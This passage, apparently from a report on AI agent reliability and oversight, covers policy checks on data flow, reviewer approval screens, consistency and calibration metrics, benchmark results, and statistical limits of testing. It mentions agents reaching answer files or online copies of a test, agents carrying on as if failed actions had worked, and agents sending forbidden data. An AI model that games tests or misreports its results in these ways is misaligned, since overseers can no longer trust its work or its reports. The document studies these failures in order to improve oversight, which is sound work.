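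*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes checks that follow such chains. Anything that depends directly or indirectly on a sensitive file counts as sensitive. The check can then block a message that would take sensitive material outside the company if an untrusted document may have influenced the message. In the invoice case, the check would also have to record whether the agent summarised the raw rows or copied them, because the permitted totals come from those rows too.

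Hossain and colleagues propose using the same trace to improve the screen where a person approves an action. Their screen quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and describes the combined effect in plain words: the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and approval would send it to the auditor. Each statement links to the recorded events behind it. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to decide whether it is one.

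In a test, 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 actions, half of which were forbidden. People with an ordinary approval prompt approved 55.0% of the forbidden actions. Showing the exact details of the action cut this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original restriction and a full log of events in time order cut it to 32.5%. With a new screen that rearranged the same facts, it was 24.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from organising it could be chance, since the margin of error runs from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. Reviewers took a median of 33 seconds with the new screen, against 16 with the ordinary prompt, and approved slightly fewer legitimate actions. When a violation depended on several steps in sequence, the new screen did no better than the log.

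The researchers would let the check decide whether to block an action when its records are complete, and send the other cases to people with the missing information clearly marked. This seems a better use of reviewers than asking them to approve everything, as long as the records are usually complete. When the researchers removed part of the records and blocked every uncertain case, the agent completed only 77% of its legitimate tasks.

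Some violations can't be seen in any single run, even with complete records. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but must not let the reasons for busy times affect what it offers. The assistant offers slot 10 when a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, but slot 11 when the same busy slot is a confidential job interview. Each offer is proper on its own, but the difference between them leaks something about the interview. Pandey and colleagues prove that a check that sees one run at a time and never blocks a proper run cannot catch any leak of this type. An auditor could compare many runs to look for such differences, but it's simpler to give the assistant a calendar that shows only free and busy times, so it never has access to the reasons.

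## How reliable are AI agents when tested?

A fixed check can stop an agent from refunding more than the customer paid for a kettle, but the model still decides whether the crack in the customer's photo is a manufacturing fault. Published tests usually give a single success rate for such work. That leaves out much of what a manager needs to know, because two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways.

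### Two agents that score 80%

Suppose a shop tests two agents on the same ten refund claims, running each claim many times, and both score 80%. The steady agent gets eight claims right every time and the other two wrong every time, while the erratic agent gets each claim right in four runs out of five.

Rabanser and colleagues capture the difference with a measure called outcome consistency. If *p<sub>t</sub>* is the share of runs in which the agent gets task *t* right, and there are *T* tasks, then

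$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and 0 if the agent gets it right half the time. The steady agent therefore scores 1. The erratic agent has a *p<sub>t</sub>* of 0.8 on every task, so it scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent can score well by repeating wrong answers, so the five-line refund program would score 1 with or without its order-date mistake.

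Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| Pass^5 | 80% | 33% |

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits a programmer who can have an agent write five versions of a function, test them all and keep one that works. It would mislead a shop whose agent issues refunds, because the agent pays the customer on its first attempt. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is a better guide for the shop.

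The steady agent isn't always the better choice, though. A clerk can take over the kinds of claim the agent gets wrong, but only if the shop can identify them. Running a claim again won't expose an error, because the agent will give the same wrong answer. With the erratic agent, the shop could run every claim twice and send it to a clerk when the answers differ. If the runs are independent, they would differ on 32% of claims and agree on a wrong answer on only 4%.

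In practice, testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the usual formula for an agent that succeeded in *c* runs out of *n*:

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Pass^*k* is the chance that *k* runs picked at random from the *n* recorded runs all succeeded. With eight successes in ten runs, pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience, but an agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row 17% of the time. The formula is right on average over many tasks, but ten runs of a single task are too few for an accurate estimate.

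### Four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues studied how aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries judge their equipment, and found the same four concerns in each. They turned these into twelve measures for agents, each scored from 0 to 1.

The first concern is consistency. Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent's outcomes, steps and resource use from one run to the next. An agent that costs ten cents on one run of a task and five dollars on the next is hard to budget for, even if both runs succeed.

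Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. The researchers divide the agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy, and cap the result at 1:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with the change}}{\text{accuracy without it}},\ 1\right)$$

An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 68% when customers phrase their requests differently scores 0.85, the same as an agent whose rate falls from 20% to 17%.

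Predictability depends on whether an agent's stated confidence helps people anticipate its failures, and it has two parts. Calibration is whether stated confidence matches the actual rate of success. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Rabanser and colleagues combine the two in a Brier score, where *c<sub>i</sub>* is the confidence on task *i*, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the agent got it right and 0 if not:

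$$P = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Suppose an agent gets 80% of claims right and reports 80% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.84, but its confidence ratings don't help anyone find the errors. Another agent is equally accurate but reports 95% confidence on the claims it gets right and 30% on those it gets wrong. Its calibration is slightly worse, but it scores 0.98, and a clerk could find every error by checking the low-confidence claims.

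To score safety, the researchers multiply the share of tasks in which the agent broke a constraint by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. Low-severity violations count as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, but not safety. Suppose an agent scores 0.85 on all three but does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks. Its safety score is 0.99, so including safety would raise its average to 0.885. The safety score alone can also hide catastrophic failures, because an agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks gets the same 0.99.

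### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, as agents on two sets of tasks. The first set was 165 questions from GAIA, which most people can answer but which require several steps, such as searching the web and reading a spreadsheet. The second was 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, which simulates customer service. An agent passes one of these tasks only if it leaves the airline's booking database exactly as it should be.

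Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature to zero, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding. They then reworded each request in five ways, including typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In separate runs, they changed the format of the data, for instance from 14:00 to 2:00 PM, or made tool calls fail 20% of the time.

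Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' public dashboard, gives these scores:

| Measure | Range over 15 agents | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% to 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 to 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.36 to 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 to 0.75 | 0.54 |
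| Tasks without a violation | 67% to 99% | 99% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 to 0.87 | 0.85 |

Agents are less consistent than their scores suggest. Over five runs, a task with a four-to-one split in outcomes scores 0.36, and one with a three-to-two split scores 0.04. An overall score of 0.87 therefore means that the agent had mixed results on roughly 14% to 20% of tasks, and 0.55 means mixed results on 47% to 70%. Agents also tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

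Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Calibration improved clearly in recent models, and violations became less common.

How disappointing this is depends partly on the scale used to measure reliability. In *New Paper*, an article about an earlier round of results, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they don't expect agents to become perfectly reliable in about three years, as a straight line through the trend would predict. They think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

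The overall score is also a poor basis for choosing an agent. The least accurate agent on the dashboard failed five tasks in six and still scored 0.69 overall. It ranked fifth for outcome consistency, presumably because it failed so many tasks on every attempt. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the measures separate and setting a minimum for each before testing begins. That seems wiser for any firm that has to act on the results.

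### Rewording, faults and wrong amounts

Rewording tasks still caused problems for many models, especially on GAIA. An airline agent has only a few tools, so a slightly different reading of a request often leads to the same action. On an open-ended question, a different reading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps then build on the mistake. However, the reworded questions were not always equivalent to the originals. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, while a reworded version names Paris, which makes the question easier.

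The high scores for faults are somewhat suspect. In Rabanser and colleagues' code outline, the test software automatically retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail in only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases. Although 20% of calls suffered a fault, an agent would therefore have seen an error in only about 2% of all calls.

*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested twelve models with a wider variety of tool problems, and the scores were much lower. GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 out of 1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.41. Hard tasks may explain part of the difference, but a manager shouldn't assume that agents cope well with broken tools.

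For every model, the most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong financial amount, such as a refund larger than the customer had paid. A fixed check on the price can block many of these errors. The six agents with the highest overall reliability broke a constraint in 1% to 6% of tasks, compared with 33% for the weakest agent. If the top six agents' rates applied to a shop with 1,000 claims a month, it would still have 10 to 60 violations a month.

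### Knowing when to call a person

Reviewers do best with a few well-chosen cases, and an agent that could tell when it was likely to be wrong could choose them. How much this helps depends on discrimination. Suppose the agent simply marks each claim as doubtful or not. If it marks a share *h* of the claims it gets wrong and a share *f* of those it gets right, and ties count as half, then

$$\text{discrimination} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{h-f}{2}$$

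Now suppose the agent gets 200 of 1,000 claims wrong and marks 200 claims as doubtful, which the shop sends to a clerk.

| Discrimination | Errors among the 200 sent to a clerk | Errors among the other 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 40 | 160 |
| 0.54 (the most accurate agent tested) | 53 | 147 |
| 0.75 (the best score) | 120 | 80 |
| 1.00 (perfect) | 200 | 0 |

At 0.75, the error rate on the claims that the agent decides alone falls from 20% to 10%, which is useful if the clerk catches the errors in the other claims. At 0.54, the rate falls only to about 18%, so picking 200 claims at random would work almost as well.

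On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The agents gave these ratings after finishing the task, when a real shop would already have paid any refund. A shop that relied on such ratings would have to ask for them before the agent could use the payment tool.

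A firm also can't correct the ratings by a fixed amount. All the agents were badly overconfident on τ-bench, but Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found that agents were underconfident when reproducing the results of scientific papers by running the papers' code. Five agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. Their confidence fell when their commands produced error messages, although the number of errors was unrelated to whether they eventually succeeded. None of the five could tell its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance.

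Test scoring may be part of the problem. Pan and colleagues argue that an agent should get credit when it recognises that it can't support a conclusion and hands the case to a person. A test that checks only the final state of the database gives no credit for handing over a case where a booking needed changing, so developers who train agents to do well on it have little reason to encourage them to ask for help.

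### Errors in the tests

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the answer key and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues also compared results on the full and corrected sets. Agents were more accurate on the corrected set, and their predictability scores improved most noticeably. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that gives the same right answer five times counts as perfectly consistent even if it is marked wrong each time.

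Mistakes in a test can also make agents look better than they are. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents working on GAIA could open a file containing the answers or look them up on websites that held copies of the test. The researchers blocked both routes before the final version of their study. In a test of 45 tasks, Nadgir and colleagues found 15 that were faulty and 20 that allowed shortcuts. Many of these problems became visible only once agents were good enough to reach them.

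The researchers also corrected their formula for outcome consistency after four readers noticed a flaw. The earlier version gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five counted the same as three in five. Consistency scores from early drafts are therefore too low.

Another weakness is that Rabanser and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to judge safety. It rated the severity of each error from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted everything from 1.5 to 5.5 as low. That range includes ratings defined as medium in GPT-4o's instructions, so the severity scores may understate how serious the errors were.

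They also ran each test with only one agent design, meaning the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. The design can matter as much as the model. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 solved 95% of their corrected tasks with one design and 51% with another. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82% with each of two designs, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. A firm therefore has to test the agent it will use, since a published score for the same model may not apply. The two sets of tasks are also a narrow sample of the work that agents do.

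### Newer models on business tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. Each model attempted each task 20 times. To pass, it had to make every required change to the records and no others, so it failed if it issued a correct refund but also altered another customer's order.

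Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, 66.5%, and a pass^20 of 47.5%, meaning it completed about 240 of the 507 tasks in all 20 attempts. If its failures had been spread evenly over the tasks, it would have completed almost none of them every time, since 0.665 to the power of 20 is about 0.03%. It is therefore fairly close to the steady agent. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, is closer to the erratic one. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

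Outcome consistency can be worked out for the other models as well, using an identity that follows from its definition. If *a* is the overall success rate and *v* is the variance of *p<sub>t</sub>* across tasks, then

$$C = (2a-1)^2 + 4v$$

Li and colleagues report a standard error across tasks for each success rate. Squaring it and multiplying by 507 gives *v*, which leads to these approximate scores:

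| Model | Success rate | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 0.63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 0.86 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 0.49 |

A manager can't tell how consistent an agent is from its success rate alone. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had almost the same success rate but very different consistency. GPT-6 Astra's results were much more repeatable than those of the older GPT-5.4, even though it succeeded less often.

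In the same tests, the main problem in 96% of Claude Opus 5's failures and 97% of GPT-6 Astra's was that the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. Sometimes agents carried on as if a failed action had worked. In many failed attempts, the agent changed the records and the attempt ended without any visible sign of trouble, so a shop that watched only for crashes would miss them.

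*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports on repeat runs of 50 tasks that already had a recorded result. The share of tasks whose score varied ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Sonnet. The average hardly changed, because tasks with a recorded success tended to score lower on the repeats and those with a recorded failure tended to score higher. A firm therefore can't assume that an agent can do every task it has passed once, since some of those passes were luck.

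On a larger set of 87 tasks, about 22% of the variance in Sonnet's scores came from differences between runs of the same task, and the rest came from differences between tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes routinely separating these two sources of variance. Repeating a task or getting a second opinion can help when the agent's results change from run to run, but a task the agent always fails needs a better agent or a person.

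### Does enough capability make reliability scores redundant?

Some people think these extra measures will soon be unnecessary, because an agent that got every task right would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report 100% confidence each time. If models keep improving, a firm could then choose a model by accuracy alone.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, and that agents are far from it on realistic work. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate agents can differ as much as the steady and erratic ones do. Researchers also keep designing harder tests as models improve, so agents will probably still make mistakes on the tests that matter. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being a separate concern in high-stakes autonomous work. They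 doubt that language-model agents are on course for that.

For outcome consistency, the objection is stronger than this reply suggests. Since *v* can't be negative, consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, the erratic agent's score, but 0.96 at 99%. A very accurate agent must therefore score high on consistency, even if it still makes some errors. Test results fit this pattern. The four most accurate agents on the Princeton dashboard also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, and Nadgir and colleagues found that more accurate agents were more consistent in their small sample of five.

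The objection fails for discrimination and for the severity of errors, because a highly accurate agent can still make severe errors or fail to recognise its mistakes. The most accurate agent on the dashboard was hardly better than chance at recognising its own mistakes, and Nadgir and colleagues' agents were no better than chance despite succeeding 93% of the time. At 99% accuracy, an agent handling a shop's 1,000 monthly claims would still make about ten errors a month. The shop's manager could not tell from the success rate whether the agent was likely to flag them, or whether one was a $40,000 refund for a $40 kettle.

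## How much testing is enough?

Suppose the shop tests its refund agent on 100 old claims, and a clerk finds no mistakes. The agent's error rate may still be well above zero. An agent that gets one claim in fifty wrong would handle 100 claims without a mistake about 13% of the time.

### The rule of three

If each trial fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, all *n* trials succeed with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians usually rule out any *p* that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is the 95% upper limit:

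$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a particular complication can rule out a rate above about 5%, but not a rate of 3%.

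If one trial fails, the limit has to allow for no failures or one:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{4.7}{n}$$

| Trials | Limit with no failures | Limit with one failure | Errors still possible at 1,000 claims a month, after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% | 30 a month |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.95% | 6 a month |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 1 a month |
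| 1 million | 0.0003% | 0.0005% | 1 in 28 years |

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 trials if none fail, or about 4,740 if the test allows one failure. The tester should fix the number of trials beforehand, because someone who keeps adding trials until the result looks good will approve bad agents more than 5% of the time.

A test with no failures is much better evidence about common errors than about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that produces nothing harmful in a test of 520 prompts. That result is about 14 times as likely if the model's true rate of harm is 0.5% as if it is 1%. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it hardly helps to tell those two rates apart. A reported failure rate of 0% means little without the number of trials, and *Limits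 of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds that AI developers count trials in different ways, such as by separate tasks or by repeated attempts at one task.

### Errors over a long task

A language-model agent may take dozens of steps on a single claim, and small chances of error add up. If each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *N* steps are right with probability *p<sup>N</sup>*. For 100 steps at 99% each, that is

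$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.99% of the time.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats this formula as only a baseline, partly because agents can recover from mistakes. An agent that notices and repairs half its errors would complete about 61% of the 100-step tasks instead of 37%. But the paper cites a study of 2,518 runs in which agents often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely caught their own errors.

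The formula also fails if errors depend on each other. Suppose an agent misreads the policy in one task out of 100, gets every step of that task wrong, and makes no other errors. Each step is right 99% of the time, and so is the whole task. If instead every 100-step task contained exactly one error, 99% of steps would again be right, but no task would succeed.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show whether it does. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy,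 with a 1% chance of failure each minute, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average failure rate is 5.5% in the first minute. After 30 minutes the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, and the rate among the remaining tasks is about 1.5%, although the agent has not become more reliable at any of them. A firm that wants an agent to do three-hour jobs should test it on jobs of that length.

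### Tests that pass or fail together

Dependence between tests also undermines the rule of three. Suppose a tester writes 50 refund claims and makes ten versions of each by changing the customer's name. If all ten versions of a claim always pass or fail together, the 500 tests provide only as much evidence as 50, and passing them all rules out only error rates above about 5.8%, rather than 0.6%. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that robot trials can be linked similarly by a shared operator or set-up.

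Software failures also tend to cluster during use, and Salako and Zhao (2022) give two reasons in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. A system's inputs often change gradually, so once they reach a region the software handles badly, they may stay there for a while. A failure can also corrupt the software's memory, making another failure more likely.

Salako and Zhao show that, in some situations, an assessor who doubts that the trials are independent should have less confidence after a test with no failures than after one with a few. A long run without failures could mean that the software rarely fails, or that its results come in long streaks and the test fell within a good one. A few scattered failures would be evidence against long streaks.

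### Testing software that never varies

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) attribute a deterministic program's failure rate to the inputs it happens to receive, as in the slow-parcel example.

Running the same kettle claim 3,000 times in the same state therefore amounts to one trial. The rule of three applies only if the tester draws 3,000 claims at random from the kind the program will handle. Common errors show up quickly in such a sample. If slow parcels trigger the order-date mistake in 5% of claims, there is a 95% chance that 59 random claims will include at least one with the mistake.

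Rare dangerous cases need their own sample. Suppose a clerk types an extra three zeros in one claim out of 100,000. A random sample of 3,000 claims has only a 3% chance of including such a slip. But the tester can create 300 of them on purpose, with different prices and products. If the program stops them all, it probably misses fewer than 1% of such slips, so they should lead to a wrong payment in fewer than

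$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

of all claims. Showing that with random claims would take 30 million of them. The saving depends on knowing how often clerks make the slip, and on the 300 examples resembling real ones.

Kaur makes a similar argument about attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. Suppose a method of attack would succeed nine times in ten against an unsafe model and one time in ten against a safe one. If the unsafe model's rate of harm on ordinary prompts is 0.1% and the safe model's is 0.05%, a single failed attack is as informative as about 4,400 harmless answers to such prompts. A method that succeeds equally often against both models provides no evidence about which one is being tested, however high its success rate.

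Pan and colleagues recommend this kind of concentrated testing for AI agents, using corrupted data, broken tools and misleading content. It works only for dangers that somebody has thought of, so a tester who has never considered product recalls will not write 300 claims about them.

### Failure rates too low to test

The refund program can get one claim in 1,000 wrong without doing much harm. For critical equipment on civil aircraft, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive. At exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

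Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test whether software meets a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met it would fail about once every ten billion hours on average.

| Copies running at once | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
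| 10,000 | 114 years |

By the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate would take three times as long, without a single failure.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by another route. They considered an observer who begins with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

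After the program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give it a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. Much greater confidence than that must come from something other than the test.

One possible source of evidence that a program is reliable is its record of improvement as programmers fix its bugs. But the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so progress slows. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for another program to the aviation target and estimated that programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would have taken about 340,000 years to find.

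A good record with earlier projects helps only a little. If a development method has produced sufficiently reliable software in all *n* previous projects, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that it will do so next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance is 92%, far too low for an aircraft's controls.

Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But different programmers tend to find the same inputs difficult. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli note that a century of testing would probably not reveal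 a joint failure that happens once in ten million hours.

They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could cover the one-in-a-billion target. The refund program is closer to this case than to an aircraft's controls, since it handles 1,000 claims a month and a computer could run millions of test claims in a day. But someone has to know the right answer to each test claim. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their earlier paper and accept that cheap simulation has made long tests more feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and its answer key are right.

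Extremely reliable software may still exist. American telephone exchanges ran complex programs and reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large failure in January 1990. But it is hard to know beforehand that a new system will do as well. Littlewood and Strigini also argue that no single numerical limit applies to all software, because the amount of evidence that can feasibly be gathered varies from system to system.

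One practical solution is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 realistic tests without a failure would support that figure, and separate safety equipment must provide the rest of the protection. The shop's $200 limit also reduces what testing has to show, because it keeps the agent's errors of judgement cheap enough that ordinary testing is adequate.

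### What a proof adds

Some programs are small enough to test completely. The refund program's inputs are whether the customer has already had a refund, whether the item has been returned, its price, and the order and delivery dates. With prices in whole dollars up to $1,000 and dates up to 100 days ago, there are about 41 million combinations, which a computer could try in minutes. Trying every combination quickly becomes impossible for larger programs.

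Formal verification replaces the trials with a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification for every input the specification covers. For the refund program, one clause might be:

The program pays a refund if the customer has returned the item and has not already had a refund, the price is at most $200, and delivery was at most 30 days ago.

An attempt to prove this about the faulty version would fail. The verification software might return a counterexample, such as an order placed 37 days ago and delivered 25 days ago, which would lead the programmer to the order-date mistake. Once the programmer fixed it, the proof would cover every combination, including ones no customer has yet produced.

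A proof that software meets its specification would not have caught the missing recall clause or Robodebt's income averaging, because in both cases the specification was wrong. The lecture slides *Dependability Engineering* advise that even software with such a proof should be able to keep working after a failure, because the specification or the checking may still contain mistakes.

A proof also assumes that the courier's computer sends the right delivery date. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that proofs could contain errors, though they expected better techniques to greatly reduce this problem. By 2011 they thought the tools had improved, but complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out false in practice.

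For an agent that judges photos of kettles, a proof can cover the fixed check on its payments but not its judgement. Nobody has written an exact rule for which photos show a manufacturing fault, so there is no specification to prove the model against. The shop can rely on the proof for the payment limit and focus its testing on the photos.

### When the evidence goes out of date

A test result applies only to the version of the program that was tested. Suppose the refund program handles 3,000 random claims correctly, then a programmer adds a rule for recalls. The new rule might introduce a fault, just as moving a counter at Knight Capital left Power Peg with no way to stop. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do.

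When deterministic software changes, much of the evidence from testing the old version is easy to reuse. The shop can run both versions on the same 3,000 claims in the same recorded states. If the versions disagree on only 12, a clerk has to check those 12, and the earlier results for the other 2,988 still apply. The claims remain a fair sample only if the programmer didn't use them to write the new rule.

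An agent that takes several steps is harder to replay, because a change in its rules can lead it into situations that the records do not cover. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes replaying each recorded run up to the point where the new rule would first act differently. Suppose the shop lowers its agent's limit from $200 to $100 and sends larger claims to a clerk. The records show what would happen to claims of up to $100 and when the agent would hand larger ones to the clerk. But if the new rule instead refused the larger payments and let the agent try again, the records would not show what the agent would do next.

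Zhao and colleagues tested this method on an agent running computer commands. Records of 7,200 runs were not enough to decide whether to adopt either of two checks that let the agent try again after a blocked action. Because the researchers had saved the state at each blocked action, they could restore it and rerun the agent from there. These reruns led to the same decisions as a live test, with half as many calls to the agent. The records also have to show when any harm happened, since a check cannot prevent harm that came before it stopped the agent.

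The method assumes that nothing else has changed, but a firm that rents its model may be unable to check this. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined whether language models favour founders with an elite education when assessing business pitches. One model's pattern of results changed within a year, although its name did not. The paper found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or a notice period. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a firm can usually keep its test questions, answer key and scoring method after a known change of model, but it needs new evidence about the model's answers.

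A change in the claims can also make evidence out of date, as the courier's bad winter did. Suppose an agent gets 2% of domestic claims and 10% of foreign claims wrong, and the share of foreign claims rises from 5% to 40%. If the rates within each group hold, the shop can work out the new overall rate without another test:

$$0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 10\% = 2.4\% \qquad\qquad 0.60 \times 2\% + 0.40 \times 10\% = 5.2\%$$

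The shop can do this only if it recorded results for each group separately. A group it has never served, such as business customers, needs its own test.

An assessor often believes, without being certain, that new conditions are no harder than the old ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has operated safely in winter and will now operate in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with the assessor's beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe. The calculation assumes that the car's software stays the same, and the researchers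 leave updates to future work.

*R-BED* (2026) recommends a register that lists which parts of the system each piece of evidence depends on and when to review that evidence. Depending on the change, a piece of evidence can be unaffected, need review or require a new test. If the courier changed its date format, the shop would have to retest the 30-day rule, but its evidence that the agent cannot pay more than $200 would still hold.

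## When should a system be given more authority?

A test can establish an upper limit on an agent's error rate, but a manager still has to decide whether that limit is low enough to stop checking the agent's decisions. That depends on how much the checks cost, how many errors they remove and how much harm an error does.

### What a review is worth

Suppose a British travel insurer uses a program to settle claims, and a clerk reviews each decision at a cost of £3. Without the clerk, 1% of decisions would be wrong. With the clerk, 0.4% are wrong, including any good decisions that the clerk spoils. Reviewing a class of decisions is worth its cost as long as

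$$(\text{error rate without review} - \text{error rate with review}) \times \text{loss per error} > \text{cost of a review}$$

The loss at which the two sides are equal is

$$\frac{3}{0.01 - 0.004} = 500 \text{ pounds}$$

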